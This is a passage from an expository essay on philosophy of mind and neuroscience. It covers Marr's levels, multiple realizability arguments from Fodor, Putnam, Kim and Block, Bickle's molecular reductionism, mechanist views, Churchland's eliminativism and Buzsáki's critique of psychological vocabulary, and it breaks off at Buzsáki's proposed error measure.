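# Whether understanding cognition requires psychological models or can proceed from neural data alone

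## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Psychologists and neuroscientists both try to explain how people and animals perceive, remember, decide and act, but they have long disagreed about what an explanation must contain. Some hold that a science of cognition can start with nerve cells, by studying how they connect, when they fire and what happens when some of them die. Others hold that researchers cannot interpret those measurements without a prior psychological or behavioural account of what the brain is doing.

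When someone reads a telephone number off a card, crosses the room and dials it, one can describe the episode in three ways. The first is that the person holds seven items in working memory, the part of the mind that, on the current hypothesis, keeps information for a short time and works on it. The second is as a procedure. *Digit span and Bisyllabic non‐word span* summarises the psychologist Alan Baddeley's model, in which a person turns the written digits into sounds and keeps the sounds in a short-term store. The trace lasts only about two seconds, according to *From Grapheme to Phonological Output*, so the person silently repeats the digits to refresh it until they finish dialling. The third is as activity in connected neurons, from the retina to the muscles of the finger.

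All of these descriptions of the act could be true together, and which one is a satisfying explanation depends a good deal on who is asking. A friend who wonders why the caller snapped when interrupted halfway across the room wants to hear about rehearsal. A neurologist whose patient has lost the ability after a stroke wants to hear about cells, and probably about rehearsal too.

The rehearsal account has consequences that we can check without neural data. In *The maxispan procedure makes the phonological similarity effect disappear* (Gorin, Camos and Barrouillet, 2024), people repeatedly rehearsed aloud only the first three or four items of a list while the rest were presented. People who did this recalled more, and they no longer found lists of similar-sounding items harder to recall than lists of dissimilar ones, as people usually do.

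### Marr's three levels

Researchers usually sort such descriptions by level of explanation, meaning the amount of detail and the vocabulary used to explain something. This approach comes from David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book on vision, Marr (1982) distinguished three levels, using a supermarket cash register as an example.

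The computational level concerns what a machine does and why. A cash register adds, and Marr explains why it adds rather than multiplies by starting from what shoppers think fair. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which the goods reach the cashier should not change the bill, and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each pile separately. Buying an item and returning it for a refund should leave a total of zero. In arithmetic these are the rule for zero (a + 0 = a), commutativity (a + b = b + a), associativity ((a + b) + c = a + (b + c)) and inverses (a + (−a) = 0), and Marr concluded that they single out addition. Strictly, other operations also obey all four rules, so the argument needs a further one, for instance, with whole-dollar prices, that a one-dollar item always raises the bill by exactly a dollar. The argument keeps the same form with this addition,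 and it does not refer to the machine's physical parts.

The algorithmic level describes how the machine carries out the computation. The register needs a way of writing numbers, which Marr called a representation, and a procedure for working on them. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and the choice affects what is easy to do. Powers of ten are easy to spot in Arabic numerals and powers of two in binary, while multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. With Arabic numerals, the register can use the procedure children learn, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when the sum passes nine.

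The implementational level concerns the physical parts. A child using a pencil may be following the same procedure as a cash register full of transistors. Marr mentions a machine made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that played tic-tac-toe by the same unbeatable method programmers had long used on ordinary computers. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the possibility that one process can occur in many kinds of material, and they disagree about what follows from it.

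For the telephone number, the computational level gives the task, which is to reproduce the digits in the same order after a short delay, and the reason for it, which is that swapping two digits would reach the wrong person. Storing and rehearsing the digits belong to the algorithmic level, and the neurons belong to the implementational level. Working memory is harder to place. *Computational Neuropsychiatry* puts it at the computational level, but Baddeley's store and rehearsal process are parts of working memory and also parts of an algorithm, so the vocabulary of psychology covers both the computational and algorithmic levels.

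Marr concluded that trying to understand perception from neurons alone is like trying to understand the flight of birds from feathers alone: "It just cannot be done." Feathers make sense only once one understands aerodynamics. He gave the example of certain retinal cells that respond one way to light in a small round patch and the opposite way to light in the ring around it. Their wiring explains how they do this, but explaining why the patch is round and has a ring requires some of the mathematics of filtering images.

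As a young man he had held the opposite view, that truth "was basically neural", and in 1969 he published a theory of how the cells of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, learn motor skills. He was disappointed that the theory, even if correct, gave little help to anyone who wanted to program a mechanical arm.

Still, Marr thought some phenomena were mainly matters of physical mechanism rather than questions for the top level. His examples were afterimages and the fact that three primary colours suffice to match any other (people have three types of colour-sensitive cell). He thought the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations, was different. Some network in the brain must have two stable states, but few people would accept an explanation that didn't mention that the drawing can be seen as either of two cubes. In a later chapter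 of *Vision* (1982), Marr also granted that the levels are not really independent, because the choice of algorithm depends partly on the hardware that runs it.

People still misread the scheme, and *Levels of biological plausibility* describes widespread confusion over what a level is. One common mistake is to equate the computational level with behaviour. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, recalls that he and Werner Reichardt put behaviour at the top level in their 1976 work on the fly, and that Marr insisted on replacing it with computation. Someone can know what an animal does without knowing what problem it is solving. Another mistake is to assume that anything called "neural" belongs to the implementation level. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, use logic and grammar to describe the problems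 that minds solve, at the computational level, and put the workings of artificial neural networks at the algorithmic level.

### Constructs and how psychologists measure them

Working memory and self-control are psychological constructs, quantities that psychologists posit to explain behaviour but cannot observe directly. To run experiments on a construct, psychologists need an operational definition, which defines it by the procedure for measuring it. A common procedure for working memory is digit span, in which an experimenter reads out a string of digits and the participant repeats it.

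Digit span tests vary between studies. *Longitudinal evidence for decreasing statistical learning abilities across childhood* used four lists at each length from three digits to nine. Participants moved up a length if they repeated at least three of the four lists correctly, and their score was the greatest length at which they did so. *Long-term memory predictors of adult language learning* allowed a second try at each length, stopped after two failures in a row, and took the longest correct string as the score.

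Suppose someone always recalls seven digits correctly and recalls eight correctly half the time. If the attempts are independent, this person has a 5 in 16 chance of passing at eight digits under the three-out-of-four rule, and a 3 in 4 chance under the rule that allows a second try. The same person will usually have a measured span of seven in one laboratory and eight or more in the other.

Researchers also differ over which construct the task measures. *Long-term memory predictors of adult language learning* treats ordinary digit span as a measure of short-term storage. It counts only backward span, in which participants repeat the digits in reverse, as a measure of working memory, on the grounds that reversing a list requires manipulating it as well as storing it. *Blunted Cardiovascular Reactivity Predicts Worse Performance in Working Memory Tasks* treats the whole test, with forward,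 backward and ascending orders, as a measure of verbal working memory. Both papers cite good reliability, with correlations of between 0.81 and 0.83 across two sittings, which indicates that the tests measure something stable. Reliability cannot establish whether they measure working memory, which is a question of construct validity.

### Kinds of neural data

Neural data are measurements of the nervous system itself, and they come in several kinds.

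In lesion studies, researchers start from brain damage, caused by a stroke or an experimenter's surgery, and look for what the patient or animal can no longer do. In a 1973 lecture that much impressed Marr, Elizabeth Warrington described patients with damage on the right side of the brain who could recognise a pail from the side but flatly denied that it was a pail when shown one from above.

Neural recordings measure brain activity as it happens. Fine electrodes inside the brain can follow single cells. Sensors on or near the scalp (electroencephalography and magnetoencephalography) track activity quickly enough to follow behaviour, but they locate the sources of that activity poorly, especially deep in the brain.

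Stimulation means activating or silencing cells and watching what changes. Experimenters use electric current, chemicals or, in optogenetics, light aimed at cells genetically altered to respond to it.

Imaging shows which regions of a living brain are more active. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, the most common method in humans, tracks changes in the blood rather than electrical signals. In *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, an essay written in 2001, the neuroscientist Buzsáki (2020) judged the method far too slow to keep pace with behaviour.

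A connectome is a map of neurons and the connections between them. Biologists have had one for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* for decades, but in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) still called the understanding of how the worm's wiring produces its behaviour "frustratingly incomplete".

Lesion and stimulation experiments are awkward cases for an approach that uses neural data alone, because the measured effect is very often a change in behaviour.

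### Discovery, explanation and prediction

People who argue over whether neuroscience needs psychology are often answering different questions. One question, about discovery, is whether a researcher who had only neural data could find out what a system does. Another, about explanation, is whether the finished account must use terms such as memory, attention or belief, however anyone arrived at it. The third, about prediction, is whether someone can forecast or simulate behaviour without either neural data or psychological theory.

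The answers can differ even for a frog. In 1953 the physiologist Horace Barlow, whose work Marr quotes at length, reported a class of cells in the frog's retina that fire most vigorously when something like a small black disc moves rapidly to and fro. He suggested that the cells were "bug detectors" because frogs turn towards such a disc, jump and snap at it, so discovering what the cells were for required observing behaviour as well as recording from cells. A full explanation of the snap might still run from retina to muscle in terms of cells and connections, without mentioning what the frog wants or believes, although "detector" is already a word about function, which makes the question of explanation harder. Someone who had watched frogs respond to discs could predict the next snap from the disc's size and movement, without an electrode or a theory of the frog's mind.

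Predicting people's behaviour has recently become practical too. Centaur is a language model further trained on data from psychology experiments. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) puts that data at more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people across 160 tasks. Given a description of a task and a participant's earlier choices, Centaur predicts the next choice, and it did this better than the specialised models psychologists had built for individual tasks. It uses no neural data and no stated theory of memory or choice, although the underlying language model learned from text in which people often discuss their own minds. Orr and colleagues regard Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour that leaves out cognition.

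Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, make the same complaint about Centaur and about a network that predicts the responses of neurons in the visual cortex of mice. They compare these models to Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles, which gave accurate positions for the planets from a false theory of how planets move. They also report that critics found Centaur sometimes predicts well without the task description by using statistical patterns in the sequence of choices, although no human participant could be doing the task that way.

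Some researchers who build such models accept the point. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) states that predicting choices, however accurately, does not explain the processes behind them. It suggests using the models more modestly, to show psychologists where to look for what their theories lack. When a network predicts people's behaviour much better than an existing theory does, the theory has missed some structure in that behaviour.

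In *Appreciating the variety of goals in computational neuroscience*, Kording, Blohm and colleagues (2020) suspected that many disagreements over the merit of models arise because modellers have different goals. After an informal survey found a wide range of goals among modellers, they proposed that authors state what a model is for.

### The main positions

The neural-first position is that researchers should begin with the brain and base their concepts on what they find there. Barlow took this position in 1972 when he wrote that describing how single nerve cells act on one another was enough for a functional understanding of the nervous system. Buzsáki also takes it when he asks neuroscientists to build their own vocabulary from brain mechanisms.

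Krakauer and colleagues defend the behaviour-first position, which is that researchers should usually break a behaviour down into its component processes before they look for the neurons that carry them out.

The integrating position is that behavioural and neural evidence have to constrain each other. Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, want both kinds of finding to carry equal weight. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that the task, the type of network and a few biological facts (a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy) together narrow down which algorithm a brain could be using.

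## Philosophical arguments for and against reducing psychology to neuroscience

To decide whether a finished science of the mind would still need psychology, philosophers usually ask whether psychology reduces to neuroscience, meaning that the laws of neuroscience would explain the laws of psychology. *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (Millikan, 1999) illustrates a simple reduction with cooking and chemistry. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. Chemists identify baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, sourness with hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide. The cooks' law then follows from how these substances react.

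### The argument from multiple realizability

The best-known argument that psychology will not reduce in this way is the one that the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1974) made in *Special Sciences*. Suppose psychologists discover a law that one mental state, S₁, brings about another, S₂ (S₁ → S₂). To reduce this law, neuroscientists need a neural state that goes with the first mental state in every case (S₁ ↔ P₁), another that goes with the second (S₂ ↔ P₂), and a neural law that P₁ brings about P₂ (P₁ → P₂). The two linking statements are bridge laws. The argument that neuroscientists will not find them runs like this:

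1. Reducing psychology to neuroscience requires a bridge law for every psychological kind, linking it to a single neural kind. (A kind, roughly, is a category that appears in the laws of a science.)
2. A law covers possible cases as well as actual ones, so the neural kind must be present in anything that could have the psychological state.
3. Different nervous systems probably realize the same psychological state in different ways, and machines with no neurons at all might realize it too.
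4. The physical side of the link is therefore an open-ended list: P₁ or P₂ or P₃, and so on.
5. A mixed list of that sort is not a kind, and a statement linking a psychological state to it is not a law.
6. So psychology does not reduce to neuroscience.

Fodor's main illustration is money. According to Gresham's law, bad money drives out good, because people spend the coins they value least and hoard the rest. People can pay with strings of shell beads, dollar bills or signed cheques. Every payment is a physical event, but a physicist who listed all the events that could count as payments would find that they had nothing physical in common that mattered to economics. The list would also provide no further evidence for Gresham's law.

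Critics have mostly attacked the fifth step. Fodor defended it with an example. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat. It follows that whenever there is either sunlight on green plants or friction, there will be either carbohydrates or heat, but this hardly sounds like a law of nature.

None of this implies that minds are not physical. Fodor assumed that each mental event is a physical event, and he thought the real purpose of reduction was to show, case by case, the mechanism by which things obey a psychological law. These mechanisms also explain why psychological laws have exceptions. If a mental state can be physically realized in a dozen ways and one of them does not produce the usual result, the law fails in that case and neuroscientists can explain why.

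The argument answers the question about explanation but leaves the one about prediction open. Someone who could follow every neuron might predict every movement without sorting neural events into psychological kinds. Fodor touched on discovery only in passing. He wrote that even if brains were on the outside, researchers wouldn't know what to look for, because they lacked a theory that sorted neural events psychologically.

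He did not regard the argument as a proof. Whether psychological and neural kinds correspond is an empirical question, and he was betting that they don't. At the time, as he put it, there were firm data for only the grossest correspondences.

In *The Nature of Mental States*, first published in 1967, Hilary Putnam argued that different brains realize the same mental states. He considered the theory that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. Anyone who holds this theory has to find a state that occurs in every animal in pain, including mammals, reptiles and octopuses. The state must also be impossible in the brain of any creature that cannot feel pain, and it must occur in any extraterrestrial that can feel pain.

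Putnam granted that evolution might have given different species the same physical state for a given psychological state, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals have almost the same structure although they developed from different kinds of cell. But the theory he was attacking identifies every psychological state with a single physical state across species, so it would be false if hunger, for example, were one physical state in an octopus and another in a mammal. He thought it overwhelmingly probable that some such case exists.

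His own proposal was that pain is a functional state of the whole animal, defined by what causes it, which other states it leads to and what behaviour results. One of his reasons was that people already identify states such as thirst this way. Nobody would call an animal thirsty if it made no effort to drink and lost no interest after drinking. Thirsty animals can therefore be expected to be functionally similar, but octopus thirst and human thirst then count as the same state partly because of how people use the word.

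### Whether a list can replace a law

A reductionist could say that pain is a disjunction of physical states: the mammal state or the reptile state or the octopus state. Putnam wrote that this suggestion "does not have to be taken seriously", but Jaegwon Kim pursued it in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992) and reached a conclusion that neither Putnam nor Fodor wanted.

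His example was jade, which people once thought was a single mineral but is two, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. If geologists examined millions of pieces of green jade and then learned that every piece was jadeite, their records would strongly support the law that jadeite is green but give no reason to expect nephrite to be green. "Jade is green" combines a law about each mineral, and the records support only the one about jadeite.

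Suppose psychologists have shown that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. Kim argued that if this is true because of how the human brain is wired, it gives no reason to expect the same of Martians whose brains are wired differently. Since pain and the list of its physical realizers always occur together, he concluded that either both can appear in laws or neither can. If the list is too mixed to appear in a law, so is pain, and there is no general science of pain that could be irreducible. If pain can appear in laws, it is hard to see why the list can't, and then the bridge law linking the two, which Fodor ruled out, is available after all.

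Kim favored the view that there are separate sciences of human pain, reptile pain and so on, each of which reduces to the neuroscience of its own species. He called this local reduction. He acknowledged that human brains also differ from one another, but replied that they are similar enough for neuroscientists to find it worth looking for mechanisms common to the species. He added that even if every brain worked in its own way, each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's brain.

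The strength of this argument depends on whether the realizers of pain have as little in common as jadeite and nephrite. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, argued that they have more in common. The laws of nature limit what kinds of things can do a complicated job. Block called this the Disney Principle, because teacups think and talk in Disney films but nothing so simple could do so in the real world. Natural selection also pushes creatures that face the same problem towards similar solutions. If people evolved to become anxious after unpredictable pains, there is some reason to expect the same of Martians who also evolved. Nothing comparable connects the colour of nephrite to the colour of jadeite.

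We can only guess how far these constraints reach. Block suggested that nothing made entirely of liquid or gas could think, but he called this example "a shot in the dark". Some of the similarities he expected are also abstract, such as following explicit rules or adjusting the strengths of many connections, and a description in terms of physics and chemistry would not reveal them.

An analogy with computers supports the case against reducing psychology to neuroscience. When a mistake in a program causes an error, the same explanation holds on every machine that runs the program, even if the machines have different circuits. Someone who insisted on a separate explanation for each kind of circuit would have more explanations but understand the error less well. The hardware account is still useful because it explains errors caused by vibration, which can't be found in any description of the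 program.

Part of the dispute is over what "reduction" means. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, separates two claims that people often confuse: that physics can explain every individual event that the higher-level sciences explain, and that physics can explain every higher-level law. Fodor's argument is against the second claim, so it gives no reason to doubt that a sufficiently detailed neuroscience could explain why a particular person winced at a particular moment.

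Kim's argument is also about explanation, and it gives little support to the idea that neural data alone can reveal how the mind works. A local bridge law states that, in humans, a certain mental state occurs exactly when a certain neural state does. To establish such a law, researchers need some way to tell when people are in the mental state.

### Whether brains really differ in the way the argument needs

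Other critics have challenged the premise that different brains realize the same mental state differently. Philosophers had largely taken this for granted, but William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1997) pointed out in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* that neuroscientists assume nearly the opposite in their work. Korbinian Brodmann, who published a map of 47 areas of the human cortex in 1909, studied 55 species from 11 orders of mammals and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded across species. Neurologists who study what one patient loses after a stroke expect damage in the same place to affect others in the same way. Researchers who scan brains average their results over many people, and the averages would show little if each brain did the task in a different place.

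These practices are evidence that human brains have much in common, as do monkeys' brains. They are weaker evidence that everyone performs a task the same way, because averaging hides differences between people as well as noise.

Bechtel and Mundale suspected that multiple realizability looks common because philosophers describe minds coarsely and brains finely. If hunger is whatever makes an animal look for food, then people and octopuses both get hungry despite having different brains. But they differ in what they eat, how they look for it and when, so a finer description of hunger would separate them too. A coarser description of brains can also group areas across species, as Brodmann's did. *Multiple realizability revisited* (1999), an expanded version of the paper, also faults philosophers for ignoring scientists' purposes in classifying brain states and psychological states.

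The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an experiment that shows how hard it is to settle whether different kinds of brain tissue can realize the same psychological capacity. Researchers redirected the nerves from the eyes of young ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the ferrets could still see in some fashion. This looks like the same capacity realized in two kinds of tissue. Sceptics replied that the rewired ferrets saw much worse than ordinary ones, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. On that reading, the experiment did not produce the same capacity in a relevantly different brain.

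Bechtel and Mundale's examples are not the most informative. Humans and monkeys inherited their similar visual areas from a common ancestor, so it is unsurprising that these areas do similar work. *Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to their argument, makes this objection and holds that the relevant evidence comes from similar traits that evolved independently. Barn owls and gerbils both locate sounds by comparing when a sound reaches each ear, but they use different circuits to do it, which makes them a real case of multiple realization.

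The grain argument therefore shows that philosophers cannot assume multiple realizability, but it leaves open how common it is. Bechtel and Mundale argue for closer ties between psychology and neuroscience partly because neuroscientists already use psychological functions to decide the boundaries between brain areas. If they are right, the argument weakens Fodor's case about explanation, but anyone who uses it to defend relying on neural data alone also strengthens the behaviour-first case about discovery.

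### From molecules straight to behaviour

The philosopher John Bickle thinks that neuroscientists can explain behaviour without any intermediate psychological level. In *Philosophy and Neuroscience: A Ruthlessly Reductive Account* (2003), he argued that a good explanation comes from intervening on molecules or cells and tracking the effect on an animal's behaviour. Figdor lists him among several philosophers who have used findings from neuroscience, in some cases about cells and molecules, to argue against multiple realization.

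His main example is memory consolidation, the process that turns a short-lived memory into a lasting one. Repeated stimulation of a synapse, the junction between two neurons, raises the level of cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule, inside the receiving cell. Cyclic AMP activates an enzyme, protein kinase A, which enters the nucleus and acts on a protein called CREB. CREB then switches on genes for the proteins that keep the synapse strong.

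Ted Abel and colleagues (1997) tested one link in this chain in mice genetically altered to reduce the enzyme's activity in the forebrain. They gave the mice a mild shock in a chamber and later put them back in it. The altered mice froze about as much as ordinary mice an hour after the shock, but less a day after it, so they could apparently form the memory but not keep it. The same molecules help to make memories last in fruit flies and sea slugs, which Bickle took as evidence that a single mechanism realizes consolidation in very different animals.

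For Bickle, psychological accounts of consolidation stop being explanations once this molecular account is available, though they may still be useful in suggesting experiments.

The obvious objection is that interpreting the behavioural test already requires psychological concepts. A mouse that freezes less may have forgotten the shock, but it may also have barely felt it or be more restless than other mice. The experimenters could conclude that lasting memory was impaired because the same animals froze normally after an hour, and they tested at two times because psychologists had long distinguished short-term from long-term memory. Without that distinction, the experiment shows only that reducing an enzyme's activity makes mice move about more in a certain box on a certain day. CREB also has functions unrelated to memory in many tissues, so no one could infer from the molecular pathway alone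 that CREB's function here was to preserve a memory.

Bickle can accept nearly all of this as a point about discovery. He claims that psychology helps researchers find the explanation but is not part of it. That is harder to defend than it sounds, because the experiment explains why an animal remembers where something bad happened to it, and the molecular chain is much the same whatever the animal remembers. An explanation of why the mouse freezes in one chamber and not another has to include which synapses changed and what their activity represents, and this requires something like the vocabulary of memory.

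### Causes at the right level of detail

A molecular cause can also be too detailed for its effect. In *Mental Causation* (1992), the philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon called Sophie who has learned to peck only at red things. Someone shows her a scarlet triangle, and she pecks. The triangle was both scarlet and red, but Yablo argued that its being red, rather than its being scarlet, caused the peck.

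Sophie would still have pecked if the triangle had been crimson, so "scarlet" includes a detail that made no difference. "Coloured" is too broad, because a blue triangle is also coloured and she would have ignored it. A cause is proportionate to its effect, in Yablo's sense, when it includes enough to produce the effect and nothing unnecessary.

One argument against reduction compares beliefs to colors. A pigeon trained to peck at red things will peck at a scarlet tile, but it would also have pecked at a tile of another shade of red, so the tile's being red is a better candidate for the cause than its being scarlet. Similarly, suppose a woman takes her umbrella because she believes it is raining. An exact pattern of activity in many neurons realizes her belief, but she would still have taken the umbrella if a few of those neurons had fired slightly later. The belief is therefore a better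 candidate for the cause than the exact pattern.

Putnam made a related point with an example that Block recounts. A rigid round peg one inch across will not pass through a square hole that measures one inch from corner to corner. The geometry explains this for pegs of metal, wood or glass, whereas a description of every particle in one wooden peg explains only why that peg doesn't fit. But Block adds that the particles explain things the geometry cannot, such as why the peg is rigid and what happens if it crumbles.

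This argument about explanation is the best reason to think that a complete neural description could still be a poor explanation. One limit is that the proportionate cause depends on the effect one wants to explain. The exact shade may help explain how quickly Sophie pecked, and the exact timing of the woman's neurons may help explain the precise path her hand took.

The argument favours general descriptions over detailed ones, but neural descriptions can also be general. If some group of cells in Sophie's brain fires at every shade of red and drives the peck, then "those cells fired" explains the peck about as well as "she saw red". The argument shows that a psychological description is necessary only if other brains, or the same brain at other times, would produce the peck through different cells. Fodor and his critics disagree about this same empirical question.

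### Psychological models as sketches of mechanisms

Many philosophers of neuroscience have given up the search for bridge laws. They hold that biologists mostly explain a phenomenon by describing its mechanism, the organised parts whose operations together produce it. The standard example is the nerve impulse, which physiologists explain by showing how channels in the cell's membrane let charged particles in and out.

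Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver applied this idea to psychology in *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience* (2011). They argued that a psychological model is a mechanism sketch, a description of a mechanism that leaves out some of its parts. Baddeley's box-and-arrow model of working memory, for example, has a store for speech sounds, another for visual and spatial information, and an executive that controls them. Each box describes a job but not what in the brain does it. As neuroscientists find the missing parts, the sketch becomes a full mechanistic explanation.

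This is a middle position because the finished account keeps the functions in the psychological model and adds the parts that perform them. But it denies that psychologists can fully explain anything on their own, and it lets neuroscientists reject psychological models. Weiskopf, in *Reductive Explanation Between Psychology and Neuroscience*, quotes a later book in which Piccinini accepts this consequence, saying that a model is wrong if nobody can identify brain structures that perform its tasks.

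In *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, Weiskopf agrees that a psychological model should describe real causes, but denies that these causes have to be separate physical parts. He counts something in a model as real if researchers can change it with specific effects and detect it by several independent methods. Rehearsal does well on the first criterion, since experimenters changed how much people recalled by having them rehearse only the first few items of a list, and didn't need to know where in the brain rehearsal takes place.

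Weiskopf also gives an example in which psychological kinds don't match separate parts of the brain. Psychologists distinguish memory for facts, memory for particular events and memory for one's own life, mostly because of how people behave and what they lose after brain damage. In brain-imaging studies, Hana Burianova and colleagues found that retrieving any of the three involves a common network, which includes the left hippocampus. Weiskopf observes that if every psychological kind needed its own part of the brain, this finding would be a reason to conclude that the three kinds of memory are really one. He thinks such mismatches may be common, since many brain regions seem to take part in many different tasks.

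The example is suggestive, but it doesn't refute the mechanists. Two tasks can use the same regions while the cells there do different things, and a scanner may be too coarse to show the difference. Psychologists may also have drawn the distinctions badly. Mechanists can reply that the parts of a mechanism may be spread over the whole brain and may belong to several mechanisms at once. But the more freely they count patterns of activity as parts, the easier it becomes to find parts for almost any model, and the fewer models the veto rules out.

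Weiskopf's view is about explanation, and it leaves neuroscientists much to contribute to discovery. Psychologists have long disagreed over whether people sort things into categories by comparing them with an average member of the category or with particular examples they remember. Models of both kinds fit people's choices equally well. In a study that Weiskopf reports, Michael Mack, Alison Preston and Bradley Love compared quantities from the two models with brain activity during a categorisation task. The activity suggested that many participants used remembered examples, while a substantial minority used averages or a mixture. The researchers were thus able to use neural data to decide between two psychological models, although neither model describes neurons.

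### Replacing beliefs and desires

Paul Churchland argued in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981) that a completed neuroscience will replace the everyday psychology of beliefs, desires, hopes and fears, because that psychology is a false theory. This is more drastic than reduction, which preserves what it reduces. Chemists, for example, can explain what baking soda is made of and still believe it exists.

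Churchland first had to show that folk psychology is a theory. People explain one another's conduct with generalisations so familiar that they hardly notice them. For example, someone who fears that something is the case wants it not to be. Someone who wants a result and believes that a certain act will bring it about will perform that act if able, unless another desire or a better plan interferes. Churchland compared these generalisations to the law that a body of mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f*/*m*. They relate states of mind through the propositions believed, wanted or feared, much as the physical law relates quantities through their numerical values.

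If folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining behavior by beliefs and desires, is a theory, it can be false, and Paul Churchland thought its record was poor. He argued that it explains almost nothing about mental illness, sleep, creativity, perceptual illusions or how memory retrieves what is relevant so fast. It treats learning as storing beliefs, although infants must learn a great deal before they have a stock of beliefs to work with. In his view, it has hardly improved in more than two thousand years, and people now explain conduct little better than Sophocles did. Over the same period people have come to apply it to fewer things, since they once explained the wind and the sea by their moods as well. Churchland also doubted that it fits with what biologists are learning about the brain.

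The standard reply is that folk psychology predicts everyday conduct extremely well. If a friend promises to be at a station at noon on Friday, one can usually predict days ahead where the friend's body will be, which no neuroscientist could do from measurements of the friend's brain. Churchland himself wrote that ordinary people explain and predict behaviour with "a facility and success that is remarkable".

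He answered that the success may owe more to selective use and generous interpretation than to insight. False theories do sometimes predict well, as Ptolemy's did for the planets. The reply therefore establishes that folk psychology predicts well, at least for ordinary conduct, but leaves open whether a finished explanation will mention beliefs. It also requires the eliminativist to explain why a theory with nothing right in it should work so often and for so many people.

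The complaints about stagnation also apply much more to folk psychology than to the science of psychology. Sophocles did not know that people recall things better when they have thought about their meaning than when they have noticed only how they looked or sounded. The levels-of-processing model of memory predicts this, and Weiskopf gives it as an example of a psychological model that can be stated in words alone. Common sense does not include a speech store that fades in two seconds, either. Even if neuroscientists one day discard beliefs and desires, they would need separate arguments for discarding constructs like these. Churchland himself uses psychological terms, including memory, learning, sleep and illusions, to list what a better theory from neuroscience should explain.

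## Whether brain research should start from psychology's vocabulary

Churchland expected neuroscientists to discard everyday psychology eventually. Buzsáki, who studies brain rhythms at New York University, thinks it is already a problem because his colleagues use it to decide what to look for. A prominent journal rejected his 2001 essay on the subject. Nearly two decades later he resubmitted the old text as an experiment, and three of the four referees recommended publishing it with minor revisions.

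Buccella, Maoz and Mudrik (2024), in *Towards an interdisciplinary ‘science of the mind’*, describe how neuroscientists have gone from explaining mental phenomena as psychologists and philosophers defined them to trying to redefine those phenomena based on findings about the brain.

### Buzsáki's complaint

In Buzsáki's description of the usual experiment, a researcher picks a term such as attention, volition or emotion, sets a task that should involve it, and looks for changes in the brain. Neuroscientists inherited these terms from philosophers and psychologists who knew little about the brain, so nothing guarantees that any of them corresponds to a single brain mechanism. People also use the same word for what they want to explain and for the explanation, as in Buzsáki's example, "we remember because we have memory".

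The old vocabulary also suggests that the brain takes in information, makes a decision and then acts. Buzsáki doubted that this sequence fits the anatomy. Signals from the senses reach the cortex through a relay called the thalamus, but nine times as many fibres run from the cortex to the thalamus as in the other direction. This is a reason to distrust the sequence, but a count of fibres doesn't show what the extra ones do, so it doesn't establish what should replace the sequence.

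Buzsáki's main illustration is an imaginary search for the brain sites behind "greediness". Experimenters scan people during a task that makes them greedy and find changes in three places. If one is the prefrontal cortex, they conclude that greed needs the prefrontal cortex, as other complex behaviour seems to. If all three lie beneath the cortex, the result is more interesting because nobody expected it. Buzsáki argued that either result shows only that three places change when people follow these instructions in this apparatus.

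Some of the problems are technical, and better experiments can rule them out. When people feel greedy, their hearts may beat faster or their breathing may change, and either could affect the scan. Buzsáki gave a more realistic example in Quanta Magazine's *The Brain Doesn't Think the Way You Think It Does* (2021): a result that seems to concern high-level cognition may appear only because the task makes people move their eyes differently.

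Brain scans can't settle what a task measured. If experimenters define greed as the number of coins a person takes from a shared pot, a critic can still say that they measured selfishness or stinginess, because nobody agreed beforehand on what "greed" covers. This is the problem of construct validity, which Buzsáki thought affected most terms in the field.

He also complained that psychologists and philosophers had produced so many terms that "they simply do not fit into our brains", which have only a few dozen distinct cortical areas. This is his weakest argument, because areas can work together, and 50 areas can form 1,225 pairs.

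Buzsáki's best evidence is a dispute from his own career about theta, a rhythm of several cycles a second in the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation. His mentor, Endre Grastyán, studied cats and concluded that theta accompanies the orienting response, in which an animal turns towards something new. Cornelius Vanderwolf, who studied rats, linked it to voluntary movement instead. Buzsáki and others tried to refute Vanderwolf by finding theta in animals that were keeping still, but critics replied that the animals were planning to move. Nobody could test this reply because nobody could say what planning was in neural terms. Other researchers linked theta to attention, perception and working memory. After fifty years and hundreds of experiments, researchers still had no term that most of them accepted.

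### His alternative

Buzsáki proposed recording from many cells at once and using their activity to measure how good a description of behaviour is. Take one cell in the hippocampus of a rat running through a maze. The researcher predicts when the cell will fire from some feature of the rat's behaviour, such as its position. The researcher then makes the same prediction from the activity of the other recorded cells. Buzsáki assumed that a cell's partners cause it to fire when it does, so a large enough sample of them should predict it well. The error in the behavioural description is then

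error = accuracy of the prediction from other cells − accuracy of the prediction from behaviour.

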